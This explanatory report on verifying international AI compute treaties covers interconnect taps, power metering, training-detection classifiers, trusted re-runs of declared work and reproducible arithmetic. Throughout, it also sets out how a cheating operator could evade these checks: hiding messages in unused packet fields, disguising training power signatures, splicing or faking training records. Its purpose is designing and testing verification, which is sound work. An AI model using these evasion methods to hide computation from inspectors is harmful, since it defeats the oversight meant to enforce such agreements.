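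Wafer-scale chips keep far more of their traffic on the wafer, where no external tap could follow it. Cerebras's WSE-3 has about 27 million gigabytes a second of bandwidth between its cores, but only about 150 gigabytes a second to the outside. However, its memory holds only 44 gigabytes, which helps the Verifier. A model the size of China Telecom's would take up 570 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 13 times as much, so its weights would have to cross the edge of the wafer during training, where a tap could sample them. But a hidden job with a small model could stay entirely on the wafer.

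### Supernodes and the choice of boundary

A tap records only traffic that crosses its boundary. If inspectors put taps on the links between supernodes, each supernode becomes a closed box, and a bigger box can hold a bigger secret. The table uses the conversion rates from the earlier sections and compares each machine with a limit of 5,000 B300-equivalents:

| Machine | Accelerators joined by the fast interconnect | B300-equivalents |
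|---|---|---|
| Nvidia rack with B300s | 72 | 72 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 77 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | about 1,100 |
| Google TPUv7 pod | 9,216 | about 5,600 |
| Largest supernode Huawei claims to support | 100,000 | about 13,300, if the chips are Ascend 950s |

A violation using 5,000 B300s would need 70 Nvidia racks, which would constantly exchange data over the links between them. The same computing power fits inside one TPU pod. China Telecom's training run would have filled more than 21 CloudMatrix machines, but a run with the same number of Ascend 950s would fit in a single Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Huawei said in September 2026 that its supernodes could grow to 100,000 chips and its clusters to 1 million, though these are future systems and the largest may never reach customers. A 100,000-chip supernode could hold nearly three violations the size of 5,000 B300s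 without any traffic between accelerators leaving it.

A hidden training run that used 10 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, over 60 days would need about 8 megabytes of data a second from outside, roughly as much as 20 GPUs send while answering customers. The Verifier wouldn't notice this by measuring the volume of traffic and would have to check the contents of traffic to storage and the outside world. But a cheat could disguise the training data as an ordinary file or as customers' prompts.

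Inspectors can also draw the boundary inside the supernode, where copper gives way to fibre. On the Atlas 950, each box would then contain 64 chips instead of 8,192, or about 9 B300-equivalents instead of 1,100, and a hidden run would have to cross thousands of monitored fibres. However, inspectors would have to sample a much faster stream, with up to 20 times as much data per accelerator as on the links between H100 servers. The boundary that matters is the smallest one that a splitter can reach, so a 100,000-chip supernode with accessible fibre between its cabinets could be easier to verify than a much smaller one wired entirely in copper.

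Huawei says its large supernodes will use near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light beside the processor instead of in a plug at the edge of the server. More of the network might then run over fibre, which would help inspectors. But they could no longer replace a plug with one that has more spare optical power, as Cankaya proposes for some Nvidia clusters.

Receivers also need more light to read faster links. With a typical 400-gigabit transmitter, a 10 per cent splitter would deliver 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts to the tap. One of the better published receivers needs about 0.11 milliwatts at that link's signalling rate, but the best one Cankaya found for the signalling rate of 1.6-terabit links needs about 0.33 milliwatts. Taps on those links would probably need optical amplifiers, which can cost thousands of dollars per link monitored simultaneously.

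### What the Prover would have to disclose

A tap can copy a signal without understanding it, but the trusted cluster has to know what the bits mean. NVLink is proprietary. Huawei said in 2025 that it would publish the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0, which would give inspectors a starting point, though they would have to confirm that the chips in the racks follow it. For a useful check, the Prover would need to supply:

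- A complete plan of the cabling, which inspectors could compare with the building.
- The packet format, including every field that software can set freely.
- A label on each transfer that gives its job, layer and training step. Cankaya expects these labels to add a negligible amount of traffic.
- The software versions, random seeds and batches (the requests a chip processed together), so that the trusted cluster can repeat the work.
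- The keys to any encrypted link.

The trusted cluster would often detect a false description of the packet format, because the packets it rebuilt from that description wouldn't match the recorded ones. Unused fields are a more serious problem, because they can hold hidden messages. If 0.1 per cent of an Ascend 950's interconnect capacity were free for such messages, they could travel at 2 gigabytes a second. At the edge of the data centre, the tap can overwrite unused fields, but Cankaya expects devices that alter traffic to be more disruptive between accelerators, where every delay slows the job.

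Nvidia's hardware usually has the advantage in verification, but encryption makes its network harder to monitor. Cankaya notes that Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Cerebras's systems don't encrypt the links between chips, while Nvidia is encrypting more of them with each generation. If the server holds the keys, the operator can save them and hand them to the trusted cluster later. Under confidential computing, the protected hardware hides the keys even from the operator, so nobody could read the data collected by a tap. Baker and colleagues suggest turning confidential computing off in normal operation and testing it occasionally on a small part of the cluster. A Verifier that wants both signed reports and readable traffic would have to settle this with Nvidia before the chips ship. With Huawei, it would also need a promise that a later update won't switch encryption on.

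### What engineers have built

The edge tap exists only as a design and a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' example data centre of 100,000 GPUs sends 320 gigabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. They argue that specialised hardware can reach that speed because its components already work in other systems. Stock exchanges use FPGA taps to timestamp trades, and engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second.

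The closest thing to a working tap for AI verification comes from Amodo Design, a British engineering company. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a test in which one server generated traffic and another received it over a 400-gigabit Ethernet link and hashed it. The receiving server had a 32-core AMD EPYC 9354P processor and an Nvidia BlueField-3 network card. It kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but fell behind when they were smaller. The BlueField-3's built-in cryptographic engine reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The traffic was artificial, and the test covered only the hashing. Amodo concludes that a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable for schemes covering more than 10,000 links, and it plans an FPGA version.

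The two fastest methods in the test use a secret key, and neither protects against someone who knows it. If only the Verifier has the key, the Prover can't recompute the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else. If the Prover also has the key, it may be able to invent different data that produces the same hash. BLAKE3 doesn't have this problem, but it matched the full speed of the link only with 9,000-byte packets. AI data centres often use packets that large, but a Prover could try to overload the tap by sending small ones.

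FPGAs have handled similar speeds in other work. FETA's *Results and deployment* reports that a network probe ran on a live research network at 2 × 100 gigabits a second and passed a laboratory test at 400. The probe monitors general traffic and wasn't built for AI verification. Data-centre links are also getting faster. Slides from Cisco (2026) show 400-gigabit ports near their peak, 800-gigabit ports growing and 1.6-terabit ports arriving for AI.

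Taps on the links between accelerators are less developed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found proposals for using programmable network cards to observe training traffic, but no published design that hashes the blocks of numbers in transit between accelerators. A first trial could use Nvidia servers joined by ordinary Ethernet, which any laboratory can buy. Testing UnifiedBus would require a Huawei supernode and, because few of those leave China, probably a Chinese partner.

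## Estimating computation from power use

A power meter on a supply cable works even if the chips encrypt their traffic or keep it inside one huge supernode. But it measures only electricity, so the Verifier has to work out how much computation that electricity powered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but warns that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations.

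Baker and colleagues call the fuller version of this idea compute accounting. The Verifier measures a site's power over some period, converts it into an upper bound on the number of operations, and subtracts the work that the Prover has declared. The Prover has to explain any large remainder. The trusted cluster separately checks that the declared work really ran.

### From joules to operations

The conversion is one multiplication:

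operations = power × time × operations per joule × utilisation

Operations per joule is a chip's peak speed divided by its power at full load. Utilisation is the fraction of that ideal output the chip achieves. It is always below 1 because chips also draw power while they wait for data. Setting utilisation to 1 gives the upper bound on computation.

| Term | Where it comes from | How uncertain it is |
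|---|---|---|
| Power | Sealed meters that both sides have inspected | Small for the meter, larger if the reading includes cooling and other equipment |
| Time | The meters' own records | Negligible if they have no gaps |
| Operations per joule | Tests on sample chips, or the maker's data sheet | More than twofold between two current designs, and up to 25-fold on a single chip |
| Utilisation | Results from similar jobs, or a model of the workload | From below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent |

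The placement of the meters affects the first term. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but the Verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power that fans, CPUs and network switches use. Metering each accelerator avoids this but may require redesigning servers to fit a meter between every chip and its power supply. Metering the unit that powers each server is a compromise. Wherever the meters go, inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They could compare the readings with the size of the cooling system, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat.

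Utilisation is harder to estimate because chips repeat some of their work. During training, it is often quicker to recompute an intermediate result than to fetch it from memory, so the hardware performs more operations than the model requires. If the Prover declares only the required operations, the repeated ones look like undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of repeated to required operations. A strict cap would make training less efficient but have little effect on running finished models, which involves no such recomputation by default.

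The Verifier could instead work in chip-hours, calculating how long the declared jobs would take on efficiently run chips and comparing that with the hours the chips were active. A Prover with inefficient software would then appear to be cheating, because its jobs take longer than calculated. Baker and colleagues propose giving such a Prover technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

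### The same 10 megawatts on two machines

Two machines from 2025 show how much the result depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports estimates from SemiAnalysis. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts and performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, draws 145 kilowatts and performs 180 quadrillion. Suppose a site supplies either kind of machine with 10 megawatts for 30 days, not counting the building's cooling:

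| 10 megawatts for 30 days | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 0.54 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| Machines | 18 | 69 |
| Accelerators | about 6,900 | about 5,000 |
| Speed in H100-equivalents (16-bit) | about 5,400 | about 12,600 |
| Upper bound on operations | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations at 50 per cent utilisation | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's peak speed, according to Baker and colleagues, so an honest Prover that spent the month on one training run would declare about half of the upper bound. On the CloudMatrix machines, the remaining half of the bound is 7 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. The Verifier can't treat all of that as suspicious, so it has to assume a realistic utilisation instead of 1. Each ten percentage points of error in that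 assumption changes the estimate by 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also above the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban.

Using the wrong chip's efficiency causes a larger error. If the Verifier applied Nvidia's figure to a site full of CloudMatrix machines, it would overestimate the site's capacity by about 7,100 H100-equivalents. Applying Huawei's figure to a site full of NVL72 racks would underestimate capacity by the same amount, which is 57 per cent of that site's actual capacity.

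The efficiency gap between the two machines is an estimate. Tom's Hardware puts it at 2.3 times, while SemiAnalysis's own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives 2.5 times in the text and 2.6 in the subtitle. Both companies have newer machines, and the Verifier would need new figures for each.

### Which side corrects a mistake

China's less efficient hardware makes a hidden site somewhat easier for foreign intelligence agencies to find, though its power use would still be ambiguous evidence. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw about 18 megawatts if it used CloudMatrix machines and 8 if it used NVL72 racks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, notes that an electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt load but couldn't tell from its size that the customer was running AI, and that a state could generate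 the power off the grid.

If the chips at a declared site are less efficient than the Verifier assumes, the estimate will be too high and the Prover will face questions about work it never did. The Prover can clear this up by letting inspectors test a chip, and has good reason to do so. If the chips are more efficient than assumed, the estimate will be too low, and the Prover gains from keeping quiet. This could happen without deliberate deception if inspectors kept using figures for the Ascend 910C after a data centre had moved to a more efficient successor.

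A cautious Verifier would assume that the Prover's chips are as efficient as the best accelerator it knows of, whoever made it, and lower that figure only after testing them. Chinese operators would dislike this rule because it would overestimate the computation done at every untested Ascend site. But it puts the burden of proof on the Prover, which has the information about its chips. The rule could still underestimate computation if a chip were more efficient than every known design, as some makers of analog and photonic hardware claim theirs will be.

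### Calibration on sample chips

Testing would start with chips that inspectors pick at random from the racks, because samples chosen by the maker might not match the rest. Inspectors would run known programs on these chips and record how much power they draw. The tests would also have to cover different temperatures, cooling conditions and chip ages, which all affect efficiency.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such tests need to cover many conditions. They multiplied matrices on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, under 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, because multiplying 8-bit numbers switches far fewer transistors than multiplying 32-bit ones. The data values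 changed it by a factor of 1.9, nearly as much as the gap between the CloudMatrix and the NVL72. Data location changed it by only 4 per cent, though it would probably matter more in memory-heavy work.

A figure for operations per joule is therefore meaningless without a number format. According to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, the NVL72's rating of 180 quadrillion operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and its rating for shorter numbers is higher. Weighting each operation by its bit length, as TPP does, would help but wouldn't be enough, because a 32-bit operation on the A100 used more than 12 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, though its numbers are only four times as long.

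Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared work could escape notice. They assumed a perfect meter and a Verifier who already knows that the declared work ran and in which format. Two limits apply. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and its energy has to fit within the Verifier's uncertainty:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

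The result is a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared format if it ran flat out. It can exceed 100 per cent, because a chip performs more operations a second on shorter numbers. The limit falls as the Verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the Verifier knows or assumes, added row by row | Most hidden work the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116 per cent |
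| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 34 per cent |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model calculations tested | 7.1 per cent |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9 per cent |

The 116 per cent figure is a worst case, combining conditions that may not be possible in a single run. But in a test, the researchers hid work worth 41 per cent of capacity while total energy use still looked consistent with honest operation, so an energy meter alone is a weak check.

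A violation of 5,000 B300-equivalents would use about 23 per cent of the chips in DeepSeek's planned cluster. If the A100's percentages held there, a 34 per cent limit would be too loose to rule out such a violation, but a 7.1 per cent limit would be tight enough. This comparison isn't reliable yet, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only one GPU model and did not extend the calculation to a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, which a Verifier wouldn't trust.

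The 34 per cent limit is particularly doubtful for Chinese chips. It assumes that the Verifier's hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the Prover's, which is reasonable for two A100s, since the ones the researchers compared agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent. With the larger gap they use to represent chips from different makers, the limit rises to about 54 per cent. To estimate the energy used by work on Ascends, a Verifier would need Ascends in its trusted cluster. It would also need to know the clock speed at which the Prover ran the work, or the limit would stay near 100 per cent. No method for checking the clock speed is ready to use, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

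### Recognising training by its signature

The pattern of power use over time gives more information than the total. Baker and colleagues suggest matching each chip-hour to the physical signature of a declared job to find hours that don't match. This avoids converting power use into operations, but a job condensed into less time with the same signature could defeat it.

Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, and each machine's processor and memory activity. The cluster's operators were cooperative, and Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-positive rate for detecting training by its power use. That rate matters because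 harmless jobs far outnumber violations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless jobs, a site running 1,000 of them a month would get 50 false alarms.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses readings from the GPUs' own sensors. They tested it on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. Accuracy was about 98 per cent overall, but detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise. The operator could also fake the sensor readings, because they pass through software that the operator controls.

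Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They recognised training mainly by a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, because it has to wait for memory during that step. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. A classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four, and 48 to 88 per cent under the last. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised that last figure to 98 per cent or more.

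These classifiers may not work on an Ascend, since they don't work reliably even across recordings of the same model of Nvidia chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own H200 recordings. One labelled every sample of a chip reading prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

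Kimpson's own method suits unfamiliar chips better, because it needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the monitored chip doing its declared work, and software then flags anything that looks different. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of five-second samples from a chip generating text and 0.1 per cent of those from an idle chip. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, the 5,000 GPUs in the 10-megawatt example would set off about 570 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raise at the same time.

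The reference recordings are the weak point, because if the operator trains a model during them, the software accepts training as normal and raises no alarm later. Inspectors would need to watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check that an alarm goes off. They would also need to spread the recordings over several days, because software given recordings from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson used one GPU and one small model, so a cloud company with hundreds of changing workloads would be much harder to monitor.

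A meter at the edge of the building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. In simulations, the method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes only two readings a second. Over a full day, it still found at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise, which in small-scale tests required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. Other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector.

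The rhythm in power use comes from chips working in sync, so a large Ascend cluster should have one too. Testing this would require metering the power use of a Chinese data centre during a declared training run, which is a far smaller request than access to Huawei's chip designs.

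## Re-running declared work on trusted machines

A power meter can support a claim that a cluster spent two months training, but the Verifier still has to find out which model it trained and on what data. The Verifier can check this directly by having the trusted cluster repeat a random sample of the work and comparing the results. Network taps and compute accounting both depend on this step.

### Sampling a training run

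During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault. To make a run verifiable, the Prover would commit to each checkpoint by sending the Verifier its hash. The Verifier would then choose random segments of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next. The trusted cluster would load a segment's first checkpoint, train on the declared data with the declared code, and check whether it arrives at the second.

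Baker and colleagues credit the idea to Jia and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 as proof-of-learning. In 2023, Shavit built on it in a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. The accelerators would securely log some values, and the rerun would have to reproduce those too.

The chance of finding at least one false segment follows the same formula as the chance of finding an altered chip: 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where *f* is the fraction of segments that are false and *k* is the number in the sample. Suppose China Telecom's run on 8,192 chips had lasted 60 days, with a checkpoint every hour, giving 1,440 segments. If a tenth of them were false, rerunning 29 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 1 per cent were false, it would take about 300. If only one were false, the Verifier would have to rerun 1,368 for the same chance, which is nearly the whole run.

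Re-running the 29 segments would take about 238,000 chip-hours, or 39 days on a trusted cluster of 256 chips of the same kind. Shorter segments take less compute to check. With a checkpoint every six minutes, 29 segments would still be enough, and the cluster would finish in four days. The Prover would have to store 14,400 checkpoints of about 570 gigabytes each. That is 8.2 petabytes, or roughly €150,000 of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their taps. Resuming a run also requires the optimiser's running averages, so storage would actually cost several times more, but still little compared with the chips.

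Later work makes the pieces even smaller. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a system that commits to the values passed between a model's blocks during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), so that trusted hardware can later rerun single blocks. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

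When the declared work is answering customers, the stored prompts can contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the Prover keep only the records that the Verifier chooses from a list of hashes. The Verifier should choose because if the rule were to keep every record whose hash falls in a certain range, the Prover could control which records were kept by making tiny changes to them until their hashes fell inside or outside that range.

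### Records of work that never happened

A matching rerun shows that the second checkpoint follows from the first, but the Prover might have made both without doing the declared training. Baker and colleagues, following Choi and colleagues (2023), therefore ask both whether the declared work gives the claimed results and whether anyone could have produced the record without doing that work.

A Prover could join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a random sample of 29 of the 1,440 segments would have a 2 per cent chance of including it. The Verifier would therefore need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

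A Prover could cheat more subtly by choosing the starting weights or the order of the training data so that the run arrives at a result prepared in advance. The defence is to make both random in a way the Prover can't control. The Verifier can also test whether a checkpoint has partly memorised the data it supposedly saw last, as models normally do. Choi and colleagues found experimental support for these checks, but only in limited tests. Random ordering also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, because that data isn't available to shuffle beforehand.

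The Prover could cheat by writing training code that overwrites the weights with already trained ones hidden in the "training data". Baker and colleagues would require the Prover to split its code into a forward pass (which computes the model's answer and its error), a backward pass (which works out how to adjust each weight) and a short update rule. The Verifier would run each part in isolation and substitute its own backward pass, so it would mainly need to inspect the forward pass.

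Under a treaty that limits total computing, the Prover might also declare more work than it did, to free chips for a hidden job. It could submit the same job twice, or declare a large model whose answers a smaller one can predict. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites work showing that a company can choose weights that reduce a large model to a much smaller computation while keeping its declared size. A rerun of the declared model would match every answer, so the Verifier would credit the Prover with far more work than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal values as well as its answers. They consider code padded with useless calculations the hardest of these tricks to catch.

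Compute accounting helps in return, because faking a record also takes computing power. If the meters leave room for only a few per cent of undeclared work, a Prover can't make a fake that needs more computing power than that.

### Why two chips give different answers

These checks all assume that the Verifier can tell a match from a mismatch. This is difficult because computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result.

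BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 257 down to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore has two answers:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give 258. With a common 8-bit format that keeps only four significant binary digits, adding 1 twice to 16 gives either 16 or 18, depending on the order. Real accelerators usually keep extra digits while they add, so their errors are much smaller, but each number a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of thousands of products.

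The order depends on how the kernel divides the multiplication among the chip's cores. Software usually picks the fastest kernel for each chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic tuning on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The tuning chose the same settings on all the GPUs for only three of nine typical matrix shapes.

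The declared number format can also differ from the arithmetic a chip performs. Nvidia's tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic, often cut each input to about 10 significant bits in nominally 32-bit work. Their internal rounding is undocumented and differs between generations. A Verifier rerunning Ascend work on Nvidia chips would have to match both the declared format and the arithmetic Huawei's circuits actually perform.

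These tiny differences can change which token a language model chooses when two candidates have nearly equal scores, and that may change all the tokens that follow. Cooper and colleagues gave maths and science questions to models with 3 to 8 billion weights and always took the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the test, 31 to 100 per cent of the answers differed between at least two of the three GPUs, although the software was identical.

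A Verifier should also expect false alarms when the prompt changes between runs. One model's prompt template inserts the current date, so up to 38 per cent of its answers differed when the test ran over two days, even though the chips were not the cause. The Prover has to save the exact prompt, including anything the software adds.

Baker and colleagues report that TPUs have long given repeatable results and that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. Inspectors re-running work on trusted TPUs could therefore expect closer matches than inspectors using GPUs.

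### Whose chips go into the trusted cluster

The simplest way to reproduce a result exactly is to use the same model of chip with the same software. In Baker and colleagues' design, the Verifier supplies, guards and operates the trusted cluster. The Prover supervises its use and restricts what information leaves, to protect the models and data inside.

An American Verifier re-running Ascend work would have to get its own Ascend chips from Huawei. An altered chip could recognise a declared job and return the expected result without computing it, perhaps by reading the answer from data the Prover had prepared. China would face the same problem with TPUs, which Google mostly keeps for itself.

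The Verifier could reduce this risk by taking chips at random from the Prover's racks, as it would for power tests. It could also change a few weights or training examples and run the job again. Nobody could have stored the changed job's answer in advance, so an altered chip would have to compute it. The Verifier could then run the changed job on its own Nvidia chips and check that the results roughly match. A chip altered to cheat only on unmodified jobs could still pass, so the Verifier would have to make the changed jobs hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

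An Ascend in the cluster also needs Huawei's software, which the Verifier would have to inspect. The alternative is to convert the Prover's program to run on the Verifier's chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes conversion in the other direction, moving two systems from Nvidia GPUs to Ascends. It calls the job "far from a recompile" and traces many failures to the accelerator, its compiler and Huawei's inference software.

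### Accepting small differences

If exact agreement is impractical, the Verifier can decide how much disagreement to treat as normal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for inference with trained models.

Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. If the Prover declares its seed, the Verifier can add the same noise to its own scores and should nearly always choose the same token. When the choices differ, DiFR measures how far the Prover's token falls below the Verifier's in total score. Rounding errors should cause small gaps, while a different model or setting should cause larger or more frequent ones. The Verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than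 generating it.

More than 98 per cent of tokens matched in honest runs. With only 300 tokens of output, the test almost perfectly identified a Prover that secretly ran a model with 4-bit weights instead of the declared 16-bit ones. This matters for compute accounting because running a smaller copy of the model could free chips for other work.

Mixing hardware weakened the test. Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by pooling honest results from A100s and H200s, used singly or in groups of four. This hardly affected the test on two models with 8 billion weights. On a model with 30 billion, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher randomness setting, though it could when the hardware and software matched.

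Different software was a bigger problem than different GPUs. When a second inference program ran the same 30-billion-weight model on an H200, its results differed from the reference about as much as results from a run with lower-precision working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the second program out of the pool so that the tolerance wouldn't hide such a cut in precision. An Ascend differs from an H200 in both its circuits and its software, so it might need a wider tolerance. An analog chip might need an even wider one because its electrical noise varies from run to run.

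Comparing internal values gives more evidence per token. In a second version of DiFR, the Prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state, and this version needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. With an A100 as Prover and an H200 as Verifier, detecting the subtler cut in working-memory precision took a few dozen tokens, with about seven bytes of fingerprint per token. The Prover would have to modify its software to save the fingerprints.

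Re-running training has been tested less. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. That is encouraging for short segments of training, but small errors grow because each step builds on the last, which is another reason for frequent checkpoints.

### Making the arithmetic identical

Cooper and colleagues tried to remove the differences instead. Their ReproFuse software uses the same kernel on every GPU and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It avoids the tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary cores, which follow a published standard for 32-bit arithmetic.

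The matrix multiplications that ReproFuse covers came out identical to the last bit on the A100, L40S and H100. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, every answer matched across the three GPUs. In the twelfth, one question in roughly 1,300 produced a different token, which Cooper and colleagues traced to a part of the model that ReproFuse doesn't control. An earlier method that used 32-bit arithmetic but allowed kernels to differ between GPUs left up to 0.5 per cent of answers different. Higher precision alone can't remove the problem, because rounding errors ten times smaller make changed tokens only about ten times rarer.

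Different chips can produce the same text even when the numbers inside the model differ. Between the A100 and L40S, the final scores were identical to the last bit at 98.4 per cent of the positions tested. Against the H100, the figure was 9.6 per cent. A tap that hashes finished answers could work with ReproFuse, but one that hashes traffic between accelerators would report constant mismatches.

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier method, but giving up the tensor cores removes the H100's main advantage. For most of the model's layers, the H100 was slower than the L40S, which has less than half the memory bandwidth. Training would probably slow down more, since it depends more on computing speed. A Prover might accept this slowdown for a small share of its work, but the Verifier needs to sample from all of that work.

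For finished models, integer arithmetic makes results reproducible with less computing overhead. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter unless a total exceeds the format's limit. For example, some 8-bit formats cap a sum at 127, so starting from 127, adding 50 and then subtracting 50 gives 77, while subtracting first gives 127. Baker and colleagues suggest letting such totals wrap around instead, and agreeing on how to round the few divisions that remain. Many companies already convert their models to integers to save memory, though those that train in 8-bit floating point would gain no speed from converting on an H100.

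The Verifier could also copy the Prover's arithmetic on a processor it trusts. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed Nvidia's tensor cores carefully chosen numbers to work out how they round and in what order they add. An ordinary CPU can then reproduce the cores' matrix multiplications exactly, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Cooper and colleagues describe this as about ten times slower, but don't state the baseline. That is far less than the 10,000-fold overhead that one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees gave for emulating another maker's chip.

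This may be the most useful exact method for Ascends. Inspectors would need sample chips to test but not Huawei's designs. They could repeat a few of the trusted cluster's calculations on their own CPUs to catch an altered Ascend. Someone would first have to do for Huawei's circuits what Badash and colleagues did for Nvidia's.

### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted cluster. The Prover translates its computation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them, without revealing the numbers. The Verifier can check the proof on any computer it trusts, regardless of who made the Prover's chips.

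The Prover does most of the extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports new measurements on Nvidia A100s. Proving one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, took 48 seconds, or 249 times as long as running the layer. Proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model of the same size took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step, and checking that proof took another 40 seconds. A model with 13 billion weights needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

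If that 11,000-fold overhead held for China Telecom's run, proving the 29 sampled one-hour segments would occupy all 8,192 chips for about 37 years. The overhead might be higher for full training, because the measured step adjusted only a small add-on to the model. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms a treaty would need. Proving a model's answers to prompts may become practical sooner. In a blog post that no outside reviewer has checked, one company claims to prove answers from a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on a single H100.

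Current proof systems work on integers, so developers first convert the model from floating point. The proof then covers the converted model, which may not give exactly the same answers as the one the Ascend chips ran. Running the model in integers from the start would remove this gap and make reruns on other chips easier.

Even with a valid proof, the Prover could have chosen weights that let a large model run with little computation. The software must also tie the proof to the declared weights. In one version that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* tested, altered weights still passed verification.

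### What engineers have tested

None of these tests compared chips from different makers:

| Method | Hardware tested | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for small differences (Karvonen and colleagues) | Nvidia A100 and H200 | 30 billion weights |
| Identical arithmetic (Cooper and colleagues) | Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 | 8 billion |
| Copying the arithmetic on a CPU (Badash and colleagues) | Three generations of Nvidia GPU | Matrix multiplications |
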